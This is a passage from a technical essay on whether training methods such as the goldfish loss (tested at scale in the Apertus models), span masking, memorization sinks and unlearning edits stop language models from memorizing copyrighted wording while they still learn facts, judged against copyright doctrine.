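Someone who already has a text can often tell whether a model trained on it, because the model predicts it unusually well. This is called membership inference. Hans and colleagues tested it with a limit of one false alarm per thousand unseen texts. Using the loss alone, they identified 97.6% of the training passages for the standard model and 8.45% for the goldfish model at $k=4$. When they also took into account how well each text compresses, which corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway, the goldfish figure rose to 88.5%. Three quarters of the tokens still count towards the loss, and their probabilities reveal that the model trained on the text. A copyright owner with access to those probabilities would still have a fair chance of showing that a developer had trained on the work.

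Hans and colleagues also attacked the model with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations at once (30 in their test) and so has more chances to guess a masked token. The model resisted this attack at $k=3$, but beam search had a larger advantage over greedy decoding at larger $k$.

An experiment in their appendix matters more for copyright. Besides exact matches, they measured BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare two texts by meaning. Models trained with the standard loss scored 97% on the training texts, goldfish models 75%, and a control 5%. The goldfish models reproduced none of the texts exactly. Hans and colleagues write that "paraphrases might still be leaked", but they also take the result as a sign that the model keeps the knowledge in a text. A high BERTScore could mean that the output states the same facts in a new way, or that it follows the original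 sentence by sentence with a few words swapped. Copyright law treats these cases very differently, and BERTScore doesn't show which one occurred.

"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" offers no guarantee that training text is unrecoverable, and it warns that near-duplicates with different masks could leak the text. It also suggests using the goldfish loss only on documents from high-risk sources, so that the model still learns from every token in the other documents.

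### The argument from varied wording

The hash of the previous 13 tokens is unrelated to the next token's meaning, so "France", "bruised" and a digit in a telephone number are equally likely to be left out of the loss. If a tokenizer splits a seven-digit number into seven tokens, the chance that a $k=4$ mask leaves all seven in the loss is about 13%. The mask therefore gives a directory that anyone may copy under *Feist* the same protection as a poem.

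Leaving facts out of the loss makes a model less likely to store them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) deliberately omits them so that its model looks them up in a database instead. If the goldfish loss favours ideas over expression, the reason must be in the data.

The most likely reason is that writers state the same fact in many ways, while a particular passage has only one wording. Each new wording of a fact puts different tokens before the key word, so the hash gives a new result. With $k=4$, the chance that the mask hides the word in every one of five independent statements is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand. Exact copies of a passage produce the same hashes every time, so the model is never trained to predict the hidden tokens, however many copies the data contains.

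This requires that facts recur in varied wording and that models learn them well when they do. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) assumes the first condition, describing facts in real data as scattered and paraphrased across many kinds of text. That seems right for facts about capital cities and famous people. Several groups have tested the second condition with facts that the model could not have seen before.

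### Tests with new facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with random birthdays, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects, employers and work cities. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could recite it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Without new wording, accuracy rose from 4.4% with one random sentence order per person to 70% with five.

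Allen-Zhu and Li then examined where the models stored the facts. In a model trained on one biography per person, a simple classifier could not identify a person's employer from the model's internal states until just before the sentence named it. The model had tied the employer to the preceding words, such as the birthday and the university, rather than to the person. In a model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer almost as soon as the person's name appeared. The single-biography model had memorized the expression but could hardly use the ideas, which is the reverse of what a training objective based on copyright law should produce.

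Two later studies suggest that the effect is smaller in realistic training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo 7B, an open model, and added passages about invented subjects to the data. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some once. Each appearance raised the probability the model assigned to the facts, but the gain then faded. Exact repeats produced larger gains that faded faster, and by the end both kinds of repetition had raised the probability by about the same amount.

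*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text processed before each weight update. When batches are small, a model overfits to repeated text unless the text is paraphrased. Large batches, which commercial developers use, prevent overfitting by diluting the repeated text with other material, so paraphrasing adds little.

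Lee and colleagues found that rewriting documents in other formats, a broader change than paraphrase, still helps. They had a language model rewrite each of 36 new documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Then they continued training OLMo 2 7B on different mixtures, each with the same number of relevant tokens. The table gives results from the run closest to real pretraining. The last column is the average log-probability of phrases taken word for word from the documents, so a number closer to zero means that the model assigns the original phrases a higher probability.

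| Training text | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct | Log-probability of original phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Only the blog, textbook and Q&A versions | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

The model that never saw the originals did best on the questions, and it gave the original phrases a lower probability than models that had seen them. The gains are modest, but this is the separation the argument predicts, and it occurred without any mask. In industry, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) similarly reports that rewriting factual documents was one of the two largest sources of that model's improvement on factual questions. Producing the rewrites still requires copying the originals, and a rewrite that follows its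 original closely could itself take expression.

Tests like these can overstate how much a model has learned. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the goldfish loss, trained models on documents about made-up events. The models learned more from varied documents, such as news stories and blog posts, than from bare lists of the same facts, even though they had memorized most of the lists. But accuracy on questions about events held out of training rose almost as much as accuracy on events in the training data. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from picking up the style of the invented world, which made the right answers easier to guess. This is less of a worry for Allen-Zhu and Li, who drew nearly all their facts at random and counted only exact answers.

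All of these experiments used the standard loss. Together they make it plausible that a model trained with a goldfish mask can still learn facts whose wording varies, but they don't measure how many it would learn. Chang and colleagues estimate that if a fact comes up too rarely, each gain fades before the next arrives and the model never learns it. A $k=4$ mask hides a key word in a quarter of its appearances, which makes the average gap between unmasked appearances a third longer. If they are right, some facts that were just common enough to learn without the mask would be too rare to learn with it.

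### Facts that appear in only one text

A new scientific result or a reporter's scoop may at first exist in only one article, so varied wording can't help much. If the key word is one token, a $k=4$ mask has a one-in-four chance of hiding it. If it does, it hides the word in every exact copy. If the fact takes three tokens to state, the mask has a 58% chance of hiding at least one of them. An article usually repeats its main finding in the headline, the opening and perhaps a quotation, so the model has several chances to learn it, but only one chance to learn a detail that the writer mentions once.

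Models are unreliable on such facts even without a mask. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a well-calibrated model will invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate of about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a similar lower bound on this error rate from the share of prompts that appear just once. So the model would not have learned some of the masked facts anyway.

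But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that one text about a person can be enough if the training data includes varied texts about other people. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a set of people who had one biography each. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and it then did the same for everyone else. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the other texts have to be similar in form.

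A real training set has plenty of celebrities in this sense, so a standard model may learn a lot from single texts. A goldfish model would learn the same habit of attaching facts to names, but it couldn't learn a birthplace that the mask hides in the only article that gives it. The facts most at risk are therefore those that only one writer has reported, and under copyright law these are as free to use as any other facts.

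### Expression that many people repeat

The model can also learn a passage in full when it appears in varied contexts. When reviewers quote a famous line, each puts different words in front of it. For the first thirteen tokens of the quotation, the hash includes some of the reviewer's own words. Across a hundred reviews, the mask hides different tokens among those thirteen, and the model can learn all of them, so the mask will do little to protect an often-quoted line of ten words.

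Long texts that always appear in the same form have the opposite problem. Statutes, court rules and old prayers are mostly free to copy, and people copy them exactly. The hashed mask hides the same tokens in every copy, so a model trained with the goldfish loss would struggle to recite a constitution. The legal doctrine of merger allows copying when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, but the mask hides wording most consistently when the training data contains no alternatives, whatever the reason.

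Plots are the hardest case. If the story about Aldo and his lamp oil stayed obscure, the model would train on only one wording, with the same tokens left out of the loss each time. But if schools began to teach it, thousands of study guides and essays would describe in different words how he stops the clock after his brother drowns and tells the inspector the date in gallons. The model would learn the sequence of events from them as easily as it learns the dates of a war, and a court might well decide that the sequence belongs to the author.

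## Masking at full scale in the Apertus models

The first large-scale test of the goldfish loss is Apertus, a family of language models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both trained on 15 trillion tokens, 750 times as many as Hans and colleagues used for the models they trained from scratch.

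A company that runs a chatbot can filter copied text out of its answers before users see them, but the Apertus team publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run the models without a filter. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, also object that filters leave the memorized text in the weights. They cite researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4 and other models on a small dataset and extracted thousands of training examples from them. Such an attack can't recover text that a model never memorized.

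### A lighter mask

Apertus uses $k=50$ and a hash width of $h=50$. The mask leaves out one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. With $k=4$, it would have left out 3.75 trillion. The team chose the lighter mask after finding in calibration runs that it was enough to stop recitation.

For each position, the algorithm, given in an appendix, multiplies the vocabulary numbers of the 50 tokens in the window, divides the product by the size of a table of random numbers, and uses the remainder to pick a table entry, which serves as the hash. The first 49 tokens of a training sequence don't fill a window, so they always count toward the loss. The main text confusingly says the mask is randomly sampled for each batch, but the appendix and the team's analysis of the method's failures both describe a hash.

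The same appendix compares the goldfish loss with the standard loss in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The team trained them from scratch on 83 billion tokens of educational web pages and old books, repeating some of the book passages up to 128 times. The standard loss led to severe memorization in this kind of set-up. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that an 8-billion-weight model that had seen 500 passages 128 times each could recite 248 of them for 8,000 tokens without an error when given only the first 50 tokens. The goldfish models had low memorization scores at all three sizes, although the largest model's scores rose slightly at the highest repetition counts.

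The goldfish models did about as well as the others on ordinary benchmarks. In each cell below, the standard model comes first.

| Weights | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | ARC-Challenge, school science | MMLU, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18.71 / 18.96 | 33.4% / 32.1% | 23.7% / 25.1% |
| 3 billion | 15.42 / 15.01 | 38.4% / 36.5% | 25.7% / 25.4% |
| 8 billion | 13.15 / 12.44 | 42.2% / 43.0% | 24.5% / 27.0% |

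At 8 billion weights the goldfish model scored best on nearly every benchmark, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that masking may help. The gaps are small and go both ways at the smaller sizes, so I read the table as showing no measurable difference. It is weak evidence about rare facts. MMLU has four options per question, and every model in the last column scored about the 25% expected from guessing.

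### Planted books

For the full run, the team used passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, as stand-ins for copyrighted books. It divided the passages into groups of 667, kept one group out of the training data, and included the passages in the other groups between 1 and 128 times each. After training, the team gave each model the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the real continuation.

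Two unrelated Gutenberg texts have a ROUGE-L score of about 0.18. Both Apertus models stayed close to that score for every prefix length and number of repetitions. The 2026 conference version of the report, *Apertus*, prints all the averages, including these for the 70B model:

| Prefix length | Never planted | Planted 128 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.169 | 0.170 |
| 500 tokens | 0.178 | 0.188 |
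| 2,000 tokens | 0.182 | 0.192 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.186 | 0.194 |

The passages planted 128 times scored higher at all nine prefix lengths the team tried, so the repetition probably had some effect. But the largest gap is 0.010, or five tokens in 500. The longest prefixes are also a less severe test than they seem, because the main pretraining of Apertus used windows of 4,096 tokens, and no window could contain a 5,000-token prefix together with its continuation.

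A low score can also come from a broken model. With greedy decoding, Apertus tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text won't match a novel even if the model has memorized the novel. For passages it had never seen, a 500-token output from the 70B model contained about 115 different tokens, while the real continuation contained about 270. The team repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most likely tokens. The output then had about 250 different tokens, close to normal prose, and ROUGE-L stayed between 0.175 and 0.180.

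This rules out looping as the whole explanation. But sampling can also miss memorized text, because one unlucky choice early on can lead the model away from a passage it would otherwise have reproduced.

The loops hint that the model did learn something from the planted books. Under greedy decoding, the number of different tokens rose from about 115 for unseen passages to about 157 for those planted 128 times. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* found the same pattern in models trained with the standard loss, which wrote more varied text when continuing passages they had seen often. But Apertus didn't retain enough of the repeated passages' wording to change ROUGE-L much.

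### Starting in the middle of a passage

The team began its prompts at the start of each passage because *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, an earlier study by four of its members, had shown that models trained with the standard loss reproduce training text best when prompted with a short prefix from the very beginning of a training window. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt skipped even the first hundred or so tokens. Longer prefixes then helped, but never restored recall to its original level.

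The researchers attribute this to models using the first tokens of a window as an anchor for retrieving the rest. To check whether the anchor was the special marker that opens each document, they trained a model that could not attend to the marker. Recall from the beginning of the window hardly changed, so the opening words must have been enough to serve as the anchor. They also found that moving sensitive text deeper into the window made it harder to extract.

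Apertus behaves differently. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took the 5% of passages that the model had memorized best and started the prefix up to 2,048 tokens into each one. Recall went up and down without the steep fall, and different passages were recalled best from different starting points. They suspect that the mask keeps the model from forming a long chain of associations back to the opening and leaves unprotected stretches scattered through the text. If so, a test that always starts at the beginning comes close to measuring a standard model's worst-case memorization, but could miss much of what a goldfish model has memorized. The averages in the table above all come from tests that start at the beginning.

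### Keats, Shakespeare and the line breaks

Out of 10,672 probes, 22 scored 0.7 or more, meaning the output shared at least 350 of the 500 tokens with the original, in the same order. All 22 came from canonical works, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. Slightly different versions of these works also appeared on many of the web pages in the training data.

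The differences between the planted Gutenberg texts and the web versions were trivial. The planted texts had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, while the web versions had line breaks in other places. Sometimes a leading space made the tokenizer split a word differently.

For example, suppose the lighthouse scene comes partway through a story that is on two websites, and only the first site has a line break after "drowned". When the program reaches "gallons" in the first copy, the line break is one of the 50 tokens in the window, and the hash is, say, 0.013. That is below 1/50, so the mask hides "gallons". In the second copy, the window has no line break and reaches one token further back, which gives an unrelated hash, say 0.64. The model therefore trains on "gallons" in the second copy, even though the mask hid it in the first.

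With only one extra token, the two copies would have identical windows again after 50 positions. But with a line break every 21.5 tokens, a 50-token window always contains at least two, so copies with different layouts may never have identical windows. With the 13-token window that Hans and colleagues used, more than a third of the positions would still have identical windows, even if one copy had Gutenberg's line breaks and the other had none.

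Copies with different layouts effectively get independent masks, so a token stays hidden in all $v$ versions with probability $(1/k)^v$. The table shows how many tokens in a 500-token passage would stay hidden on average, assuming the model is trained on each version often enough to learn from it.

| Versions of the passage | Hidden in all of them, $k=50$ | Hidden in all of them, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
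| 1 | 10 | 125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 8 |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.5 |

At Apertus's setting, if a passage appears in two layouts, the model has an 82% chance of training on every token in it. With a $k=4$ mask, some tokens would probably remain untrained even after three or four layouts.

Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-duplicate of a training text is effectively training text too, especially if the passage is famous. On that view, the Gutenberg group labels are wrong for the classics, because a speech from *Hamlet* in the "never planted" group could still have appeared in the training data hundreds of times.

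The planted copies, by contrast, were identical every time, which is the easiest case for a hashed mask. The team's conclusion that its method "effectively prevents verbatim memorization of training data" is well supported for such copies, at least up to 128 of them. For texts that circulate in many versions, the best evidence is the 22 failures, which count against that conclusion. The overall failure rate of 0.2% (22 in 10,672) can't be taken as the risk for a famous book, because most Gutenberg books are obscure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't give a separate rate for famous books.

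#### Bestsellers

Like *Hamlet*, a bestselling novel still in copyright appears on the web in many versions, including pirated e-books in several formats, excerpts, and long quotations on fan sites, each with its own line breaks and quotation marks. The mask is therefore weakest for the works that people copy most, whose owners have the most money at stake and the most reason to sue.

Apertus also tries to keep such works out of the data. The team checked which websites had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025 and removed their pages from the whole dataset, including pages collected as far back as 2013. But the filter works site by site, so even if a publisher blocks crawlers, a copy of its novel on another site stays in the data unless that site blocks them too.

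Developers could try computing the hash on a copy of the text without line breaks, spaces or punctuation, while still training on the original. That should handle the differences the team found, but it would not help with translations, abridgements or editions with modernized spelling.

### The stretches between masked tokens

With $k=50$, long stretches of text remain unmasked even when every copy is identical. A span of $n$ tokens contains no masked token with probability $(1-1/k)^n$.

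| Length of span | No masked token, $k=50$ | No masked token, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 72% | 1% |
| 50 tokens | 36% | less than 0.0001% |
| 100 tokens | 13% | practically 0 |
| 256 tokens | 0.6% | practically 0 |

The eleven-word extracts in *Infopaq* are about sixteen tokens long. With Apertus's setting, nearly three quarters of extracts that long have no masked tokens, so the model trains on them exactly as it would with the standard loss. A typical 500-token passage has about ten masked tokens and usually contains an unmasked run of more than 100 tokens, enough for a whole paragraph.

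An average over 500-token outputs is a poor way to find recitations this short. For the 70B model, the longest unbroken match with the original averaged 5 tokens for unseen passages and about 6.5 for those planted 128 times. That increase could mean that most passages matched for one or two more tokens, or that the model recited 50 tokens of one passage in thirty and nothing of the others.

### No 70B model with the standard loss

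The masked tokens alone can't explain Apertus's low scores. A model that had memorized everything except those tokens would reproduce about 49 tokens, on average, before it reached the first masked one, but Apertus usually made an error much sooner.

The mask may also weaken the model's memory of the tokens around each gap, as it seemed to do in the *Harry Potter* test. The comparisons at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights show that a $k=50$ mask can make a large difference.

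The other possibility is that Apertus would have forgotten most of the planted passages anyway. They made up about 2% of the data in the smaller experiments but only about 0.02% of the first nine trillion tokens that the 70B model trained on. The last passages appeared before the 12-trillion-token mark, leaving three trillion tokens of other text to overwrite them. However, among the best-memorized passages, those planted early scored higher than those planted late, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets may differ in difficulty.

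A 70B model trained on the same data with the standard loss would settle the question, but nobody has trained one, presumably because it would double the training cost. The 22 failures show that Apertus can memorize long passages when the mask fails, but they are only a rough substitute because the Bible and the Constitution must appear on the web far more than 128 times.

The Gutenberg test also measures only wording, so the low scores don't show whether Apertus can retell a novel's plot in new words. To allow study of this, the team planted a modified version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' documents about made-up events. It also planted random strings of tokens with varying text in front, designed to get around the hash. The report's memorization results cover only the Gutenberg passages, but the weights and the planted data are public, so outside researchers could run both tests.

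### Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, describes it as an update rather than an entirely new model. The team continued training from the original weights, using 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion more for the 70B.

The model's documentation, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, mentions "methods to prevent memorization of training data" without naming them, and confirms that the model comes with no output filter. Copyright owners can ask for the removal of their work, and the team responds by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But version 1.5 inherits what version 1.0 memorized, and filtering a book out of the new data doesn't delete it from the old weights, although further training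 may weaken the memorization.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, evaluate the new models on languages, images, audio, tool use and safety, but their report has no section on memorization. AIAL's outside audits did not test what the models can recite either. They grade the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, largely because the summary mentions web crawlers without saying how the team used them. AIAL's page on the first release, *Apertus*, gave an A and an A+.

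Public AI, which hosts the models internationally, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Its training run would be a good opportunity to plant the same passages in several layouts and see how many the model can recite.

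## Objectives aimed at chosen text

A hash is as likely to hide a fact as a metaphor, so a developer who wants to hide more expression and fewer facts has to choose the text that the model shouldn't learn to reproduce. The available methods differ mainly in who or what chooses it.

### Spans that people pick

The simplest method keeps the masked loss and lets people choose which tokens to mask. Developers already do this when they fine-tune chatbots. They leave the user's question out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested whether the same method prevents memorization. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 125 million weights, on emails from the energy company Enron. In 100 of the emails, they replaced the sign-off with an invented 59-token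 signature for a university mascot, Blizzard T. Husky, that included an address and a telephone number.

When prompted with "Best Regards, Blizzard T. Husky", the model trained with the standard loss produced the full signature in all 100 samples. When prompted with only a space, it produced the signature 47% of the time. The model trained with the signature masked never produced it from either prompt.

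A second experiment tested whether masked text still works as context. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted a nonsense phrase, "milk represent particular", into 100 emails and put a fixed notice at the end of each. They masked the phrase but not the notice. The trained model responded to the phrase with the notice in 89% of samples, and never wrote the phrase when generating from an empty prompt. It had learned what follows the phrase without learning to write the phrase itself, which is roughly what one would want from a model trained on a copyrighted book.

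But Kosireddy and Lucas counted only verbatim copies, so they would not have counted a sample with the right telephone number and the wrong street. They also knew where the signature was because they had inserted it themselves. It is harder to decide which parts of a novel to mask. If the whole book is masked, the model gets no training signal from it unless some unmasked text follows, such as questions and answers about the book.

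### What a model keeps from text it only reads

Some experiments at OpenAI bear on whether training on those answers would make the model store the book. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries, which are invented training records that each contain a known secret. In one test they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, to sort bank customers' queries by topic. For each canary, the model trained on a reply that gave the topic, the customer's name and a four-digit code. The masked input also showed the code in one condition, but had "[redacted]" in its place in the other. The researchers then hid the code in both conditions and checked whether the model still associated it with the customer.

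They measured this by exposure. If the true code ranks $r$th when the model scores all 10,000 possible codes, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

The maximum score is 13.29, for a model that ranks the true code first. A model that has not memorized the code will typically rank it near the middle, at about 5,000, and score about 1.

With redacted inputs, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances. With visible codes, it was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, hardly better than guessing. A model can predict a visible code by copying it from the input, so storing which code belongs to which customer reduces its loss very little. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the model trained with visible codes copied the new one every time. If the input hides the code, the model can reduce its loss only by storing the association. Inputs that spelled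 out the code in a cipher of fruit names generally produced exposures between those of the redacted and visible inputs.

The model trained on printing the secret in both conditions, so the experiment did not test masking. It does suggest that a model could train on answers about a masked chapter, or even on quotations from it, and mostly learn to look things up in the chapter. Unfortunately, a customer's code is a fact, so the mechanism that keeps wording out of the weights would keep facts out too.

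Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that exposure depends on what else is in the data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 on their own, but reached the maximum when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often. The planted books in Apertus are canaries too, so a different mix of books might have given different scores.

Masked text may also leave traces in the weights. Masked tokens contribute no error, but they affect the model's predictions for later tokens and therefore the updates. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. Personal names appeared in the records but not in the plans. To test for memorization, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. Llama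 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after it. However, the correct completions included only 15 different names both times, and for the larger Llama 3.1 8B the count fell from 83 to 48. This is weak evidence of leakage, but it is enough reason for a developer to test for it.

### A second model as the labeller

The token-labelling rule derived from the merger doctrine used a reference model and a threshold. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar method to protect private data. A public model scores overlapping windows of four tokens by how unlikely they are. In the main test, the mask hides a token if all four windows that contain it score above the threshold, and it also hides exact repeats of the hidden text.

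In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B was fine-tuned on chats about a coding library that was newer than the model. Ten thousand of the chats each contained one of 100 invented private values, such as a username or an account number. An attacker who had about the first three quarters of a value and 128 attempts could recover 66.3% of the values after ordinary training and 2.3% after training with the strongest mask. The model trained with that mask still learned to use the library. Random masks of the same size gave no protection. The goldfish loss reduced extraction but also substantially reduced coding performance.

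The method also worked for style. Ten invented users each had a harmless habit, such as adding needless parentheses. The share of tasks in which the model showed a user's habit at least once in five attempts fell from 23.6% to 1.3%. A mask made with perfect knowledge of the habits reduced it to 1%.

These successes hid material that copyright doesn't protect. An account number is a fact, and a habit with parentheses is a manner of writing that anyone may adopt. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that the mask also hides useful material that the reference model predicts poorly. They measured how well surprise separates the text they wanted to hide from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.88 for private values in code, 0.66 for personal information in a broad collection of texts, and 0.50 for telling fabricated citations from real ones. None of their eleven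 settings involves separating expression from ideas. A history book full of new facts would probably be as hard a case for the mask as the telephone directory was for the merger rule.

A better-matched reference model might help. *TRAP* (2026) uses one trained on the other half of the same collection. A token stands out if the model that trained on a record predicts it much better than the model that didn't. Facts that many records share occur in both halves, so they don't stand out. This is close to the comparison with a model that never saw the work, which the doctrine of independent creation suggests. On student essays and clinical cases, the method reduced memorization to near the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to provide a mathematical guarantee, lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. But a fact that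 appears in only one record would stand out as much as a phrase that appears only there, and a bestseller with copies in both halves might not stand out at all.

### Neurons to throw away

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) lets the model memorize repeated text, then deletes the part of the model that memorized it. The labeller is whatever tool finds duplicates. Each document gets an ID, which all its copies should share.

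The method divides the neurons in part of each layer into a shared group, which is active for every document, and a pool of "sink" neurons. In the small-scale experiments, 70% were shared and 30% were in the pool. The ID determines which sink neurons are active while the model trains on a document. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

This relies on models forgetting the exact wording of one story more easily than grammar or common facts. Thousands of documents reinforce grammar and common facts in the shared neurons, while updates from other documents keep overwriting the story's wording there. The story's own sink neurons are active less often, so they are overwritten less and the wording accumulates in them. Once the sinks predict the story well, the loss on it is low, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons.

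An earlier attempt confined updates from repeated documents to designated neurons. The resulting model predicted new text worse than a standard one, and removing the designated neurons made its predictions even worse because the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

The theory behind the method is about a two-layer linear network. Ghosal and colleagues assume that one set of its features serves general language and a separate set could hold memorized text. They prove that ordinary training does not converge to the solution that keeps the two apart. They also bound how much memorized text ends up in the shared neurons when sinks are available. Real language models are not linear, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

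In the smallest of these tests, the model saw 100 children's stories 128 times each. A standard model's loss on them fell almost to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories, and predictions on new stories were about as good as the standard model's. In larger tests, on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still benefited from the repeated data, predicting new stories better than, or about as well as, models that had seen each story once.

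Suppose a model that never saw a story has a loss of 1.5 per token on it. Its chance of generating a particular 50-token passage from the story is $e^{-75}$. At 66% of that loss, the chance is $e^{-49.5}$, which is about a hundred billion times higher but still practically zero. So the average result probably rules out recitation, but it doesn't make the model equivalent to one that never saw the text. An average can also hide a few passages that the model has memorized, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate extraction.

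Isolation persisted when 10% of the repeated documents had a wrong ID, but weakened considerably at 50%. Famous books are again the likely problem, because the duplicate finder may not recognize two editions of a novel as the same document. The editions then get different IDs, and the network treats their shared wording as general knowledge.

### Editing a finished model

All of these methods have to be in place before training, whereas *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) starts from a model that already recites a text. Someone, presumably a copyright owner or the developer's lawyers, supplies the list of texts, and the method aims to suppress their exact sequences. Russinovich and Salem, who work at Microsoft, justify this by saying that copyright frameworks focus on expression rather than ideas.

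The program goes through a listed text and picks one target token after every five. At each target, it takes the model's ten most likely tokens, deletes the correct one and rescales the others. If the model gives "bruised" 96%, "grey" 2%, "dark" 1% and the other seven 1% combined, the new goal is 50% for "grey", 25% for "dark" and 25% for the rest. A "forget" loss pulls the model towards this goal, while a "maintain" loss keeps its predictions at the other tokens as they were. Russinovich and Salem don't use the standard loss to maintain those predictions because it would teach the model even more of the text. When they left out the maintain loss, the model's general performance dropped sharply.

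The experiments tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights on ten synthetic articles, which the models had first memorized, and on excerpts from ten novels, including *Harry Potter* and *Moby-Dick*. The longest match with the articles fell from more than 360 words to four or five, and the longest match with the novels fell to between two and five. The paper calls this measure the longest common subsequence, which would normally allow gaps between matching words. Even unrelated articles would share more than five words in order if gaps were allowed, so the figures must be for unbroken runs.

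Short runs of matching words don't alone rule out a close copy. If a model recited a 380-word article with every sixth word changed, no run would exceed five words. But that copy would keep two thirds of the article's adjacent word pairs, whereas for the novels the overlap in word pairs fell to a negligible level. Russinovich and Salem also print an example in which the edited model's text diverges completely from the original.

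The evidence that the models kept the *meaning* is much weaker. Russinovich and Salem want an edited model to know what *Harry Potter* is and to answer questions about it, but their four benchmarks cover exam questions, common misconceptions and common-sense reasoning, not the targeted books or articles. Scores mostly changed by less than a percentage point, although Qwen 2.5 7B lost about two points on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. These results show that the edit did little general damage, but they don't show whether the models still know, for example, the plot of *Moby-Dick*.

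*ParaPO* (2025) describes another way to edit a finished model, in which the model's own recitations determine the targets. The method samples passages from the training data and keeps those that the model can continue almost exactly. It pairs each such passage $x$ with a paraphrase $y$ that has the same meaning, then trains the model to prefer the paraphrase by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

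Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. If the paraphrase keeps every detail in order, like the second version of the lighthouse scene, the model learns to favour a text that a court could well treat as a copy.

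### A character instead of a string

The closest attempt to keep a model from learning a protected character comes from image generation. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a caption. In *Beyond Memorization*, Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) want such a model to learn what a panda doing kung fu looks like from a picture of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, without learning Po's own appearance.

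They write two captions for the picture. The main one is "a panda doing kung fu", and the forbidden one lists Po's yellow shorts, his waistband, his bandaged ankles and so on. For each caption they compute a gradient, the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the model fits the picture better. They then subtract from the main gradient the part that points in the forbidden direction (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

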